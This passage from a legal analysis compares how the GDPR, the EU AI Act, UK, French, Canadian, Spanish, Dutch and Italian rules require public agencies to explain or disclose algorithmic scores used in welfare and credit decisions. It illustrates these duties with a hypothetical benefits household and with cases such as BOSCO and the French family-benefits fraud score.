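British law separates automated from assisted decisions more sharply. Since 5 February 2026, Article 22C of the UK GDPR has required safeguards for significant decisions that use personal data and have no meaningful human involvement. According to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026), these safeguards include information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. For most kinds of personal data, Britain has also dropped the EU rule that forbids such decisions unless an exception applies. Article 22C doesn't cover a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced it.

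Huq argues that an older duty partly fills this gap. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the education secretary had ordered a council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. He doubted that the council could select pupils for the grammar schools in time if teachers refused to help. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers, so he had not informed himself adequately.

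Huq thinks an official who relies on an AI recommendation must similarly inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. An official dealing with the household would need to know, for example, that most files with a score of 0.43 contain no mistake. Under the existing cases, though, judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries it made. Paul Craig, who wrote a textbook on administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks the standard is adequate, because information about the system becomes central to a rational decision once an official relies on it substantially.

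Even if the courts accept Huq's argument, *Tameside* requires the official only to find things out, not to tell the household about them. The argument would mainly give the household a ground for asking a court to set the decision aside.

In the United States, Colorado's SB 26-189 is due to start on 1 January 2027. A welfare claimant there would have to check whether its duties fall on public agencies or only on businesses, because the state's earlier AI statute, SB 24-205 of 2024, covered decisions about essential government services but placed a deployer's duties on a "person doing business" in Colorado. That phrase fits a contractor running a scoring system better than it fits a welfare office. Unless the new statute clearly includes agencies, constitutional due process is the safer basis for a claim.

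### The household in three versions

Suppose the household's score of 0.43 leads to an inspection, and one of three things happens: the inspector clears the household, the agency suspends payments during the inspection, or an official who has seen the score cuts the benefit because of unreported wages. The table assumes that Article 86 already applies to the agency's system and that the system counts as high-risk AI.

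| Outcome | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 86 | UK Article 22C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected and cleared | Doubtful: the effect may be too small | Doubtful, for the same reason | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| Payments suspended | Yes if automatic; disputed if an official relied on the score | Probably yes | Yes, unless a human was meaningfully involved |
| Benefit cut by an official | Probably not | Disputed | No, if the official's involvement was meaningful |

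Even if the household is cleared, its file was still chosen fully automatically, so the dispute is about the effect of that choice. AlgoSoc expects Article 22 to miss most systems that flag suspected fraud for human investigators. An inspection leaves the household's entitlement unchanged, and a short check of a few payslips would not be significant on any ordinary reading. A home visit or a demand for months of bank statements could be significant. If the housing supplement is a proxy for ethnic origin, the household might also argue that being singled out is itself a serious effect.

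A suspension takes money away from people who may depend on it. HMRC's Child Benefit enquiries show that this can happen to thousands of eligible families, and an agency that withheld a month's income could not easily defend this by saying the suspension was temporary. Whether Article 22 applies depends on who suspended the payments. If the software did it as soon as the score passed 0.35, Article 22 applies, and the agency needs a law that authorises the practice and contains safeguards. The same would be true if an official approved every suspension without reading the file. If the official reads each file but nearly always follows the score, Article 22 would cover the suspension on the broad reading of SCHUFA but not on the narrow one.

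The official's cut has a legal effect, and the agency must state its grounds under the ordinary duty to give reasons. Whether it must also explain the score is less clear. SCHUFA is little help to the household, because fewer than half of inspections at this score find an incorrect payment, far short of "almost all cases". Under Article 86, the household could point out that without the score nobody would have inspected its file and found the wages. The agency could reply that the cut rests on the wages alone.

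The agency's reply is weaker if the evidence was ambiguous. Suppose one payslip could have belonged to either of two months, and the official chose the month that counted against the household. The score may have influenced her, and Wendehorst and Dorffner's test would probably cover that use of the score. In Britain the household would have to show that her involvement was not meaningful, or else rely on *Tameside*.

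### Whether human involvement should lower the duty

There are good reasons to require less explanation from an agency when an official makes the decision. She can notice that a supposed income change was only a corrected payslip, which a formula can't do, and she can give her own reasons. Officials also use computer outputs in much of their work, so a duty to explain every output would be expensive and produce many explanations nobody wanted. The Commission took a similar view when it left a right to explanation out of its draft AI Act. According to AlgoSoc, the Commission was confident that testing, risk management and human oversight would reduce the risk of wrong or biased decisions, and that existing legal remedies would deal with the rest.

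Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, is the first argument against a lower duty to explain when an official reviews the score. Wendehorst and Dorffner observe that Article 22, as lawyers commonly read it, took almost no account of this bias. An official who sees a high score may read a payslip more suspiciously without realising it, and her written reasons will then leave the score out. A lower duty also gives agencies a reason to add a reviewer who changes nothing, and outsiders can rarely detect this.

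Human involvement seems a better reason to change the explanation than to drop it. The agency would explain both the official's conclusion and the score's contribution. Cost is a real concern, but a test based on the score's influence and the harm to the person would already exclude trivial uses. Influence is difficult to prove in a single case, though agencies could make this easier by recording how often officials depart from the score. If officials depart from it in a third of cases, they are probably exercising their own judgment, whereas one departure in 500 would suggest that they rely on it much as the banks relied on SCHUFA.

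## What the explanation must contain

An agency would not help the household much by telling it only that a risk model had selected its file, or by sending it a printout of the model's code. In 2025, Europe's highest court gave its first detailed guidance on the content of an explanation. France and Canada had already written lists of what to include for their own public bodies.

### The dispute over the GDPR

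The GDPR does not define the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that organisations must give people about solely automated decisions. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not include an explanation of the decision made about a particular person. The GDPR explicitly mentions a right to such an explanation only in recital 71, which is not binding. Articles 13 and 14 also require organisations to describe the logic, but mostly around the time they obtain the data, when they can describe only how the system works in general. Wachter and colleagues thought the same words in Article 15, which covers access to one's own data, should have the same meaning.

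Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year that information must be meaningful to the person who receives it, so it must help her use her rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate an explanation of the system from an explanation of one decision. For example, if the household knows the agency's formula and its own three inputs, it can work out its result.

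According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this academic debate lasted six years. Even if Selbst and Powles had won it, most assisted decisions would not have been covered. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) finds the wording of the Council of Europe's modernised Convention 108 more generous to individuals. The convention gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing when an organisation applies the results to them, even if the decision is not solely automated.

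### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

A case about a phone contract costing €10 a month largely settled the dispute. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, whom the courts call CK, because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019.

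It still told her nothing more. CK knew only that the company had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it had sent her showed very good credit standing, the opposite of what the operator had apparently been told. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the company had done enough. She challenged this in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's list included:

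- the personal data the company had used
- the formula
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the company to hand over the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how much the GDPR requires organisations to explain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judges held that Article 15 contains "a genuine right to an explanation", both of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. Their main reason, which is close to Selbst and Powles's argument, was that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The organisation must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's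 data to reach the specific result, so a general explanation of the system is not enough.

The word "actually" matters in CK's case. If the profile the operator received differed from the favourable score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it arrived at the unfavourable profile, and can't substitute a tidier calculation that it didn't use.

The CJEU also ruled that an organisation can't comply merely by sending a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity doesn't excuse the organisation from explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of her data the organisation used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand how the organisation used them. That addition isn't in the matching paragraph of the English judgment, but it fits the ruling's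 requirement to explain the procedure actually applied.

An agency can still include a formula. The household's formula is simple enough to print below a few plain sentences. But the CJEU did not go through the expert's list item by item or clearly decide whether people are entitled to the weights.

Instead, it suggested that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. The agency could tell the household: "If you had not recently moved, we would not have inspected you." This is true but incomplete, because removing the income changes or the housing supplement would have had the same effect. If the agency had wrongly counted an income change, a letter that mentioned only the move would draw the household's attention away from the mistake. Such a letter would probably not satisfy the judgment anyway, because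 it wouldn't show which of the household's data the agency had used.

According to the CJEU, checking whether the data are correct falls under the separate, general right of access to one's data, so the household should ask for its records as well as an explanation. The records would show which three income changes the agency had counted.

A benefits agency would have only a weak argument that the judgment requires less of it than of a credit-rating company. The CJEU's answer covers automated decisions within Article 22(1) generally, and recital 71 lists an explanation among the safeguards that should apply "in any case". The agency's argument would be that the CJEU linked the explanation to the rights in Article 22(3), whose wording covers decisions based on a contract or on consent, while an agency usually acts under a specific law.

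### Trade secrets and secret fraud checks

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a member state can't decide in advance what must be weighed case by case. An organisation that considers part of an explanation secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure protects other people's data, such as the scores that the Vienna expert wanted CK to receive.

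If the agency had bought its model from a company, it could not just refer the household to a confidentiality clause. This procedure would have helped Houston's teachers somewhat, because somebody independent would have seen SAS's calculation. But a person who gets only part of the explanation has to trust that the authority examined the rest competently, and the procedure can be slow. CK won her first court case in 2019, and the matter was still before the Vienna court more than five years later, when the CJEU told that court how to proceed.

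A welfare agency is more likely to worry that people will learn how to avoid inspection than that it will reveal a trade secret. That worry doesn't make the information a trade secret, because a trade secret must have commercial value. To withhold information for this reason, the agency would need a law that satisfies Article 23 of the GDPR. Such a law can restrict the right to the information for important public aims, including social security, but it must be necessary and proportionate, respect the essence of the right, and set out the scope of the restriction and safeguards against abuse.

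### "Role" and "main elements" in the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act calls for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements, but the Act defines neither "clear" nor "meaningful". *The Right to Explanation* (Dirutigliano and Baldini, 2025) notes that the Act also does not require the Commission to issue guidance on Article 86, and predicts years of uncertainty.

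"Role" is the easier term. AlgoSoc infers from it that the article covers systems whose part in a decision ranges from advisory to decisive. On that reading, the deployer should have to tell the person where its system falls in that range. In the household's case, the agency would tell them that the score selected their file for inspection, and whether the official who later cut the benefit had seen the score.

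"Main elements" is harder to interpret because the article refers to the elements of the decision, not of the system's output. If an official cut the benefit because of unreported wages, the main elements could be those wages and the rule that counts them as income. The explanation would then largely repeat the ordinary statement of reasons. The phrase could also include the data that produced the score, at least where the score influenced the official. In that case, the household would learn that its income changes, its supplement and its move affected the score.

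Simona Demková, a legal scholar at Leiden University, gives an example on the law blog MediaLaws of how little a deployer's explanation might need to contain. It concerns ETIAS, the EU's system for screening travellers who don't need a visa. Suppose an officer refuses someone permission to travel and explains that he searched ETIAS and manually verified the output. Demková thinks this would most likely satisfy the wording of Article 86, although the traveller would learn nothing useful for a defence. The officer could not say whether the output resulted from discriminatory profiling, because he doesn't know how the system works internally.

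Demková would therefore read Article 86 together with public authorities' duty to give reasons. Authorities would have to explain decisions well enough for people to defend themselves and for courts to review the decision, and consult the system's provider where necessary. But Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the deployer alone. Dirutigliano and Baldini add that deployers would have to secure the provider's help by contract, often from a weak bargaining position. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes a partial remedy, a standard card that explains a system's individual outputs and could help providers meet their existing duty to inform deployers.

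The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, wants the explanation to contain much more. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC says it should include the system's purpose, the specific data the system used and how it reached the outcome. It should also help people spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight, so they can complain to a market surveillance authority. BEUC argues that the CJEU defined the GDPR explanation by looking at what people need it for, and that the same approach should apply to Article 86.

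The argument from purpose is sound and is supported by recital 171, under which explanations should give people a basis for exercising their rights. That makes the ETIAS officer's answer hard to defend. But BEUC goes too far when it treats the wording of the two laws as the same. The GDPR requires information about the logic involved, whereas Article 86 requires an explanation of two subjects, and an account of how the provider validated its data is hard to fit into either. An authority that receives a complaint can also investigate the data.

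Dirutigliano and Baldini suggest an intermediate explanation that would include the data that significantly influenced the decision, the part played by the key features, the norms behind the process and a causal account. The agency can give a causal account of its own calculation, for example, that moving house added 0.6 to z. It can't truthfully say that moving house causes incorrect payments, because the model shows only that the two are correlated. A letter that didn't distinguish between these claims would make the score seem better founded than it is.

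On the most defensible reading, the agency must state what the score was for, which main inputs produced it, what the official did with it, and the grounds for the final decision. A court could still accept less information about the inputs, particularly if the score was used only to select the file.

Two national courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86. In a dispute over unpaid phone bills, a court in Sofia asked whether a customer may learn which algorithm and parameters produced his invoices, and whether a court may demand the source code (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA*, 2025). In the other case, C-245/25, one question is whether an expert can satisfy the right to an explanation by using professional skill and experience to verify the system's outcome (EU Law Radar). A yes would bring the law close to the ETIAS officer's answer. Smith (2026),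 in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, thinks that neither case can succeed on Article 86, at least for now. Apart from the timing, phone billing does not appear to be on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### The French list

French law is more specific. Under Article L. 311-3-1 of the code that governs relations between the public and the administration, an individual decision based on an algorithm must mention this openly. The person can then ask for details. A decree of 2017 lists what the agency must provide, in intelligible form:

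- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and their sources
- its parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
- the operations it carried out.

The list covers assisted decisions as well as solely automated ones. It expressly includes the weights, a point the CJEU left open. It doesn't include the legal grounds, because French agencies must already state the law and facts behind most unfavourable decisions.

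The duty gives way to several protected interests, including the detection and prevention of offences, which is a large exception for anyone scored for fraud. An agency could also argue that choosing a file for inspection is a preparatory step, not an individual decision.

In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let agencies make more solely automated decisions. It approved the law partly because an agency may not base a decision on an algorithm alone if disclosing how the algorithm works would reveal protected secrets. The agency must also control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm was applied to them. The Council concluded that a system that rewrites its own rules without the agency's control and approval can't be the sole basis of a decision.

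This condition affects the choice of model. A neural network that stops learning before the agency starts using it doesn't rewrite its own rules, so it meets that part of the condition. It may still fail the other part if nobody at the agency can explain in detail how it treated a particular claimant. The condition applies only to solely automated decisions, so an agency can avoid it by giving an official a genuine part in the decision.

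### Canada's graded duties

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess each system's impact before using it and place it on one of four levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with little, brief and reversible effect, to Level IV, for decisions with very high and irreversible effects. At the higher levels, a human must make the final decision.

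The directive covers many assisted decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive applies even when an official only sees a score while deciding. The guide also counts opening an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. The directive doesn't cover software that only applies clear statutory criteria, such as a minimum age, or systems that departments developed before April 2020 and have not significantly changed since. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt.

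Under the 2023 version of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, departments using the lowest-impact (Level I) systems must publish an explanation of common results. For systems with more impact, they must also send the person a meaningful explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service or involves regulatory action. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed more detailed wording, which may differ from the text later adopted. Under the proposal, every department would publish a general account of its system, covering the input data and their sources, the criteria, the results of any reviews or audits, and whatever people need to interpret the output. Above Level I, a person refused a benefit would also be told the reason or justification for the decision, the principal factors behind the output (for example,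 the weights of certain factors) and how officials used the output.

People receive this letter without asking for it, which makes it more useful to those who don't suspect that a model played a part in their case. But the department itself assesses the level. If it rated a fraud-selection model as Level I because an inspection seems minor, the directive would require only the general account for a household that later lost its benefit, though other laws might require more. The directive is also an internal government rule. The Treasury Board can impose consequences on departments that break it, but the text gives claimants no right to sue.

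### The regimes compared

The table assumes that each regime applies to the decision. The Canadian column follows the 2024 proposal for systems above Level I.

| | GDPR Article 15 | AI Act Article 86 | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must ask | The person | Probably the person | The person, after the decision mentions the algorithm | Nobody, if the agency refuses a benefit |
| Data used | Yes | Disputed | Yes, with sources | Yes, in the published account |
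| Weights | Unsettled | Disputed | Yes, as applied to the person | Possibly, among the principal factors |
| Role of the human | Not a separate item | Yes, at least in outline | Yes, through the algorithm's contribution | Yes |
| Legal basis of the decision | No | Disputed | Under a separate duty to give reasons | The reason or justification |
| Route of appeal | Complaint to the data protection authority | Not mentioned | Under separate rules | Yes |

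### What the household would learn

Suppose the agency's software suspends the household's payments as soon as the score passes 0.35. The agency could probably comply with the GDPR by sending a short letter: "Our records show at least three income changes in a year, a housing supplement and a recent move. Without any one of these, we would not have suspended your payments." If the household asked for its records, it might discover that one income change was only an employer correcting a payslip. With two real changes, the score would have stayed below the threshold, so the suspension would have no basis even under the agency's own rule. The household would not learn from the letter that the income changes counted twice as much as the move.

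Under the French list, the explanation would include the weights and the operations, which are enough to recalculate the 0.43. The agency might refuse to disclose them in order to protect its fraud checks. But if secrecy prevented it from disclosing even how the algorithm works, the Constitutional Council's condition would bar it from suspending payments on the score alone.

In Canada, the household would receive the main factors without asking if the suspension counted as denying a benefit and the department had placed the system above Level I. It would also be told how to challenge the decision. The published account is the most natural place to say that about 57 of every 100 households with this score have no mistakes in their files. None of the European rules clearly requires the agency to disclose this figure, but disclosing it would stop the household, and perhaps the official, from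 reading a high score as proof of fraud.

If the official cuts the benefit instead, Article 86 matters more, because the GDPR probably doesn't cover her decision. On the narrowest reading, the agency could comply by writing only that a risk model selected the file and an inspector then found unreported wages. That wouldn't help the household much if it disputes which month a payslip belongs to. A fuller explanation would include whether the official saw the score before she chose the month that counted against the household. The Canadian proposal addresses this by requiring an account of how officials used the output.

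The household would also want to know why the housing supplement adds 0.9. The French list would reveal the weight, but it doesn't clearly require the agency to explain that the weight came from past inspections that may have singled out people with the supplement. BEUC's reading of Article 86 comes closest to requiring this, because the agency would have to disclose possible bias in the data. In Canada the household would find this out only if a reviewer had noticed the problem and the department had published the results.

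## Publishing the algorithm and explaining the case

The household can't tell from its own letter whether 0.9 is a fair weight for the housing supplement. The weight applies to every household with the supplement, and judging it takes statistical training, the formula and data on many files. Publishing the algorithm gives researchers and campaigners part of what they need to do this. An explanation instead helps the household check its own case, because only the household is likely to know that one of its three income changes was an employer correcting a payslip.

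Researchers may find a bad weight in a published formula, but a payslip error may go unnoticed if the agency doesn't tell people their inputs. An accurate letter lets each household check its own facts, but if the formula stays secret, nobody outside the agency can see that it has applied the same mistaken rule to thousands of households. Spain's BOSCO program gave people it rejected for the electricity discount neither kind of information.

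### BOSCO

Electricity companies use BOSCO, a program that draws on tax, social-security and other official records, to check whether an applicant for a discount counts as a vulnerable consumer. Under stricter rules, everyone who already had the discount had to register again by the end of 2018. According to the Free Software Foundation Europe's article *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, the number of beneficiaries then fell from 2.4 million to about 1.5 million, although an estimated 4.5 million met the conditions. The tighter rules and the compulsory new application would both have reduced the numbers, so the drop doesn't prove that the software was faulty.

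But rejected applicants were contacting Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies. One was a widowed pensioner whom BOSCO had automatically rejected. FSFE explains that her status entitled her to the discount even if her income was over the limit. In 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's source code to find out whether the program had made such mistakes systematically.

The ministry did not reply. In February 2019, Spain's transparency council granted Civio the technical specification, the test results and any other documents that would show how BOSCO worked. It refused the code on grounds of intellectual property. A court in Madrid upheld the refusal in December 2021, as did a higher court, the Audiencia Nacional, in April 2024.

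Both courts also accepted that releasing the code would be dangerous. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court judgment that ended the case, reproduces an IT official's evidence. He warned that attackers could study the code for unknown flaws and use them to read applicants' records, which may show that someone has a disability or is a victim of gender-based violence. He added that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

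The Audiencia Nacional argued that BOSCO is only a tool within an administrative procedure, which ends in a decision that a court can review. On this view, the lawfulness of the decision does not depend on the software. This is largely right for a single applicant. The widowed pensioner could prove her entitlement with her pension papers, without seeing the code. However, BOSCO's response contained no reasons, so she might not know what she had to prove. People who trusted the computer would not go to court at all, and a judge who corrected her case would leave the faulty rule in place for everyone else.

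In September 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that Civio should get the code. The court considered it important that BOSCO decides automatically and without giving reasons, so one error can have a "multiplier effect" and deny the discount to thousands. On intellectual property, Civio reports that the judges found only a vague risk of harm. They considered this protection weaker when the state owns the program and does not sell it.

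The judges criticised the lower courts for accepting the experts' security warnings without weighing them against the public interest. If the mere possibility of an attack justified secrecy, no public body would have to release code. The judges accepted that disclosure can create risks, but thought designers could usually foresee them and that outside scrutiny might expose flaws sooner, though they acknowledged that this benefit was hypothetical too. They also pointed out that applicants' data are separate from the program, so Civio could read the rules without seeing anybody's file.

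A right of access to the code does not mean that the code has been published. Neither Civio, writing about a week after the ruling, nor FSFE, writing in February 2026, reported that the ministry had handed it over. The precedent also applies only in Spain. A Dutch volunteer lost a similar case over the code of an app that shows parliamentary debates, though that app doesn't make decisions about people.

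Even with the code, Civio could establish only whether BOSCO's rules match the law. If the tax office sends BOSCO the wrong income for someone, BOSCO can wrongly reject her even when its rules are correct. She would need to know which income figure BOSCO used, and Civio's case did not seek that information.

### The French family-benefits score

In France, a national agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), published the code of its scoring model while defending a lawsuit that aimed to stop the scoring altogether. Cnaf runs the network of local offices that pay family, housing and minimum-income benefits to 13.8 million households. Its model estimates which households are most likely to have been overpaid by more than €600 over six months. Overpayments can result from honest mistakes as well as fraud. Cnaf's press pack, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de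 l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), adds that checks also find people who are owed money, but the model is not used to find them.

The model is a logistic regression, like the household's formula, and Cnaf says it chose this method because people can read the effect of each variable. Since January 2026 Cnaf has used a new version with two formulas. One has 17 variables and covers months before the government began pre-filling claimants' income declarations, and the other has 11 and covers the months after. Cnaf combines the two results using a weighting. It left out nationality, gender, address and place of residence, as well as earlier inspections and how often people log in to their accounts.

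In *Mémoire en observations*, a brief of 30 January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, lists many of the published weights as odds ratios. An odds ratio is e raised to the power of the weight, so the household's weight of 1.2 for income changes would be about 3.3. An odds ratio above 1 raises the score, and one below 1 lowers it.

| Fact about the household | Before pre-filling | After pre-filling |
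|---|---|---|
| Benefits averaging over €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit averaging over €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| A child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Two or more changes in minimum-income entitlement in 24 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Partner without work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The effects on the odds multiply. Suppose a family with none of the features in the first three rows has a 5% chance of a large overpayment (an invented figure). Its odds are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. For an otherwise identical family with all three features, the newer formula gives odds of 0.053 × 2.9 × 2.6 × 2.1, or about 0.83, which is a probability of about 45%. Anyone can do this calculation now that the weights are public.

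### The lawsuit and the internal study

Fifteen organisations brought the case before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024. They had asked Cnaf to abandon the scoring, and its director had not replied. According to a brief on the website of ANAS, a social workers' association among the plaintiffs, French law treated this silence as a refusal on 16 September 2024, and the organisations want the court to annul the refusal. The study *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes* (2025) calls this litigation exceptional.

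At that time the code in use was secret. Cnaf published the new version on 15 January 2026, but the plaintiffs say that five days later it filed a brief still defending the secrecy of the older model they had challenged. La Quadrature du Net, the digital-rights group leading the case, formally requested the older model on 28 January. A person whom that model selected in 2025 therefore can't learn from the published code which weights applied to her.

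The plaintiffs also obtained an internal Cnaf study from October 2025 that compared the highest-scoring 5% of households with claimants in general. According to the plaintiffs' brief, single parents, unemployed people, low-income households and households with a member from outside the EU were over-represented in the highest-scoring group under both the old and new models. Cnaf replied that the study was not reliable or significant, although its own statistics department wrote it using data on all claimants.

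The most detailed figures are for single parents and come from a working group of the agency's ethics committee, whose discussion Cnaf summarises in *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025). Among single parents' files, 31% had a long-lasting overpayment, compared with 18% of all files. Single parents accounted for 27% of long and large overpayments. If these two measures of overpayment are close enough to combine, they imply that single parents make up roughly 16% of claimant households. Single parents had 40–43% of the top 5% of scores, and under the old model they had 49% of the top 1%.

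Inspectors work from the top of a ranking, so even when the arithmetic is correct, a group with a moderately higher average risk can fill a much larger part of the list than its share of the actual overpayments. The outcome also depends on staffing, so nobody could find it in the code. The working group expected single parents to make up around half of those checked if Cnaf inspected 1% of households, and 40–43% if it inspected 5%.

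However, somebody reading the code might find part of the cause. No variable is called "single parent", and the working group concluded that the variable for the adults' employment did not discriminate directly against single parents. Almost all single parents fall into a large mixed category with an odds ratio of 1. But the older of the two formulas multiplies the odds by 1.9 for households that could receive child maintenance, whether or not they declare any, and many of those households must be single parents. The newer formula has no such variable, and single parents' share of its top scores is slightly lower, though the formulas also differ in other ways.

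Cnaf argues that a model for means-tested benefits has to use people's economic circumstances, and that it needs these facts to calculate entitlement anyway. The plaintiffs answer that calculating someone's benefit and choosing that person for a check are different uses of the same fact. They are right, but that doesn't settle whether using the fact to choose whom to check is unlawful. To rule on indirect discrimination, the court will have to decide whether better targeting justifies the extra checks on these groups. La Quadrature du Net (2026) reports that, in an opinion sent to the court in October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, the French ombudsman, found serious discrimination.

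The two sides also disagree about whether the score is itself an automated decision, as the credit score was in the SCHUFA case. According to Cnaf's press pack, a human chooses whom to inspect, and the score is one factor in that choice. The working group's notes contain evidence for both sides. Under the old model, inspectors left 37% of files with scores of 0.9 or more unchecked for a year, but they checked almost every file in the top 1%. These findings are consistent if far more than 1% of files scored at least 0.9. Inspectors would then have real discretion over many high-scoring files but almost none over those at the very top.

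By January 2026, ten more organisations had joined the case, and La Quadrature du Net expected a hearing in the spring. The Conseil d'État does not appear to have published a ruling in case 498440 by early December 2026.

### What an inspected claimant learns from the code

An inspected claimant can learn from the code that Cnaf did not enter her nationality or address into the formula. She can also see that having a grown-up child raises the score and that a higher income lowers it. If she has the technical skill and a complete record of her benefits, she may be able to reconstruct her own score.

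She can't learn whether the score had anything to do with her inspection. According to Cnaf, the model accounted for 6.5% of the 2.5 million checks that inspectors carried out in 2024, on documents or in person. The rest began for other reasons, such as an inconsistency in the file, a report from another body or random selection. La Quadrature du Net (2026) says that several thousand checks a year start with a request from the police, who don't have to justify it. It filed a separate lawsuit about this in November. A claimant who works out that her score is high might wrongly conclude that it explains her inspection.

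Even if the model did select her, her position in the list depended on everyone else's scores and on how many files the local office could handle. She also can't learn from the code whether her records are right. If Cnaf still listed a student son as living at home, for example, that could raise her score, and she would discover it only by seeing the data in her file. She would have to request the details of her case under the French rules on individual decisions, which may not cover the choice of a file for inspection.

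The ethics working group advised Cnaf to explain the model's purpose, construction and effects in language claimants could understand. This would make the published material more useful, but it would still explain only the system as a whole. A claimant would learn more about her own case from a sentence in the inspection letter stating whether her score had led to the check, and which of her data had raised the score most, than from the four programs Cnaf has put online.

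### The Dutch and Italian judgments

The Dutch state kept the details of its welfare-fraud system SyRI secret, and even the District Court of The Hague did not get the information it needed to verify how the system worked. The state described SyRI as a fairly simple comparison of records, while the plaintiffs suspected something closer to data mining, and the court could not tell who was right. The law also did not require the state to tell people that there was a risk report about them. The court did not demand full publication of the code, but it found that, given how little anyone could check, the legislation had too few safeguards to justify the intrusion into private life.

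In judgment 2270 of 2019, Italy's Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, set out what openness requires. The case concerned teachers whom an algorithm had sent to posts far from home, apparently without regard to their preferences. The court held that an algorithm used for an administrative decision must be "knowable". People must be able to find out who made it, how they developed it, how it reaches decisions, which priorities it applies and which data count as relevant. The authority must also translate the technical formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can read it.

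In judgment 8472 of the same year, the court added that a company that supplies such a tool to a public body can't rely on secrecy to prevent this. The court also required measures against discrimination and the involvement of a person who can check and correct the result.

The Italian requirement is easier for a layperson to use than a right to source code. A teacher who learns that the program filled posts in one category before considering another can argue that this order was unlawful. But a description in words is useful only if it matches the software, and the two can diverge. The software for Australian job-seeker payments, for example, kept applying a rule after the law had changed it. Somebody has to compare the description with the code, and few affected people could do that themselves.

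### Algorithm registers

Public algorithm registers are meant to let people know which systems exist, so that they can ask for the code. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, the Netherlands launched a national one in 2022, and Britain has a standard form that central government departments must complete for certain tools. Entries typically give the system's purpose, the kinds of data it uses, the role of officials and a contact address, but they rarely include the weights.

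The best available counts suggest that public registers have large gaps. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had disclosed 433 AI systems to it, only 5% of which were in the public register. In March 2025, the British Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by that January. Both figures are about two years old, and the registers may be fuller now. The figures are also based on different definitions, and neither is a count of scoring systems. Still, a claimant who looked up her benefits agency in a register and found nothing could not safely conclude that it had no model.

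Public bodies write their own entries in algorithm registers, so an entry may describe a score as "support for staff" when staff nearly always follow it. Journalists and auditors can use a register to decide where to look, but they need other evidence to find out how officials use the system.

### Whether disclosure helps people avoid checks

The Dutch state defended its secrecy about SyRI by arguing that people would change their behaviour if they knew the indicators. Agencies that select people for inspection often make this argument, and sometimes they are right. A family living abroad that knew HMRC looked for absences of more than 12 weeks could avoid detection by flying home every eleventh week. The risk depends on which facts a score uses and how hard it would be for someone to change them.

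Many of the facts used in Cnaf's model would not help someone trying to evade a check. A parent with a 20-year-old child can't change the child's age. A claimant can't undo the changes in her entitlement over the past 24 months or reduce the average amount she received over the past 12. She could claim less in future, but she would give up money to lower her chance of a check. If she takes a better-paid job and her score falls, the agency has no reason to object.

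The objection is stronger for facts that the agency knows only from claimants. Someone could misstate a working partner's employment status or conceal self-employment. This is already the kind of fraud that inspectors hope to find, but the published weights might help a claimant choose which lie to tell. Comparing declarations with tax and payroll records is a better defence than secrecy, because it also works against people who have guessed the indicators.

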